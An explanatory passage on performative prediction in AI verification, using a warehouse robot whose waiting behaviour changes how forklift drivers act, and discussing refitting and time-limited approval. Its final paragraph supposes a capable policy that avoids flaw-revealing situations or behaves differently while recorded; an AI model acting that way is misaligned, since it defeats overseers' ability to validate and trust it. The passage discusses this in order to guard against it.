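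Perdomo and colleagues named this problem "performative prediction" in 2020. Suppose a robot never waits at a crossing while the engineers record their data, and forklift drivers cut in front of it on 10% of trips. The engineers set the robot's wait to 10 seconds multiplied by this rate, which is 1 second. The drivers notice, and each second of waiting raises the rate by 5 percentage points.

The rate therefore rises to 15% after deployment. The engineers refit the model and increase the wait to 1.5 seconds, which raises the rate to 17.5%. If they keep doing this, the wait approaches 2 seconds and the rate approaches 20%. If each second of waiting raised the rate by 12 points instead of 5, the rate would keep growing until drivers cut in on every trip.

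The first model was wrong on the day of deployment, even though it described the recorded data perfectly and the robot had passed the crossing on every run. More data from before deployment would not have helped. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting settles on a final model if the environment responds weakly enough and the function being minimised is well behaved enough. That model matches the data that its own deployment produces. Like the limit that Borkar and Varaiya found, it may still be wrong about what a different policy would cause.

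In principle, the engineers could make the drivers' expectations part of the state, so that the transition probabilities stay fixed. But the recorded drivers had never met a robot that waits, so the data would contain none of the states that matter after deployment. A verifier that allows for any driver behaviour within a speed limit doesn't have this problem, because its proof covers whatever the drivers learn to do within that limit.

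The difficulty grows with capability because people will use more capable systems in more places and rely on them for more decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues say developers should assume that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. They also suggest approving a system only for a limited period, after which it has to pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. This gives the environment less time to change and shortens the time the proof has to cover, but the proof for the first period still depends on data from before deployment.

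A capable policy may also influence the data people collect about it, for instance by avoiding situations that would reveal a flaw or by behaving differently while being recorded. Both the world model and the validation runs could then look accurate while describing behaviour that won't continue after deployment, so people need some evidence whose selection the policy can't affect.
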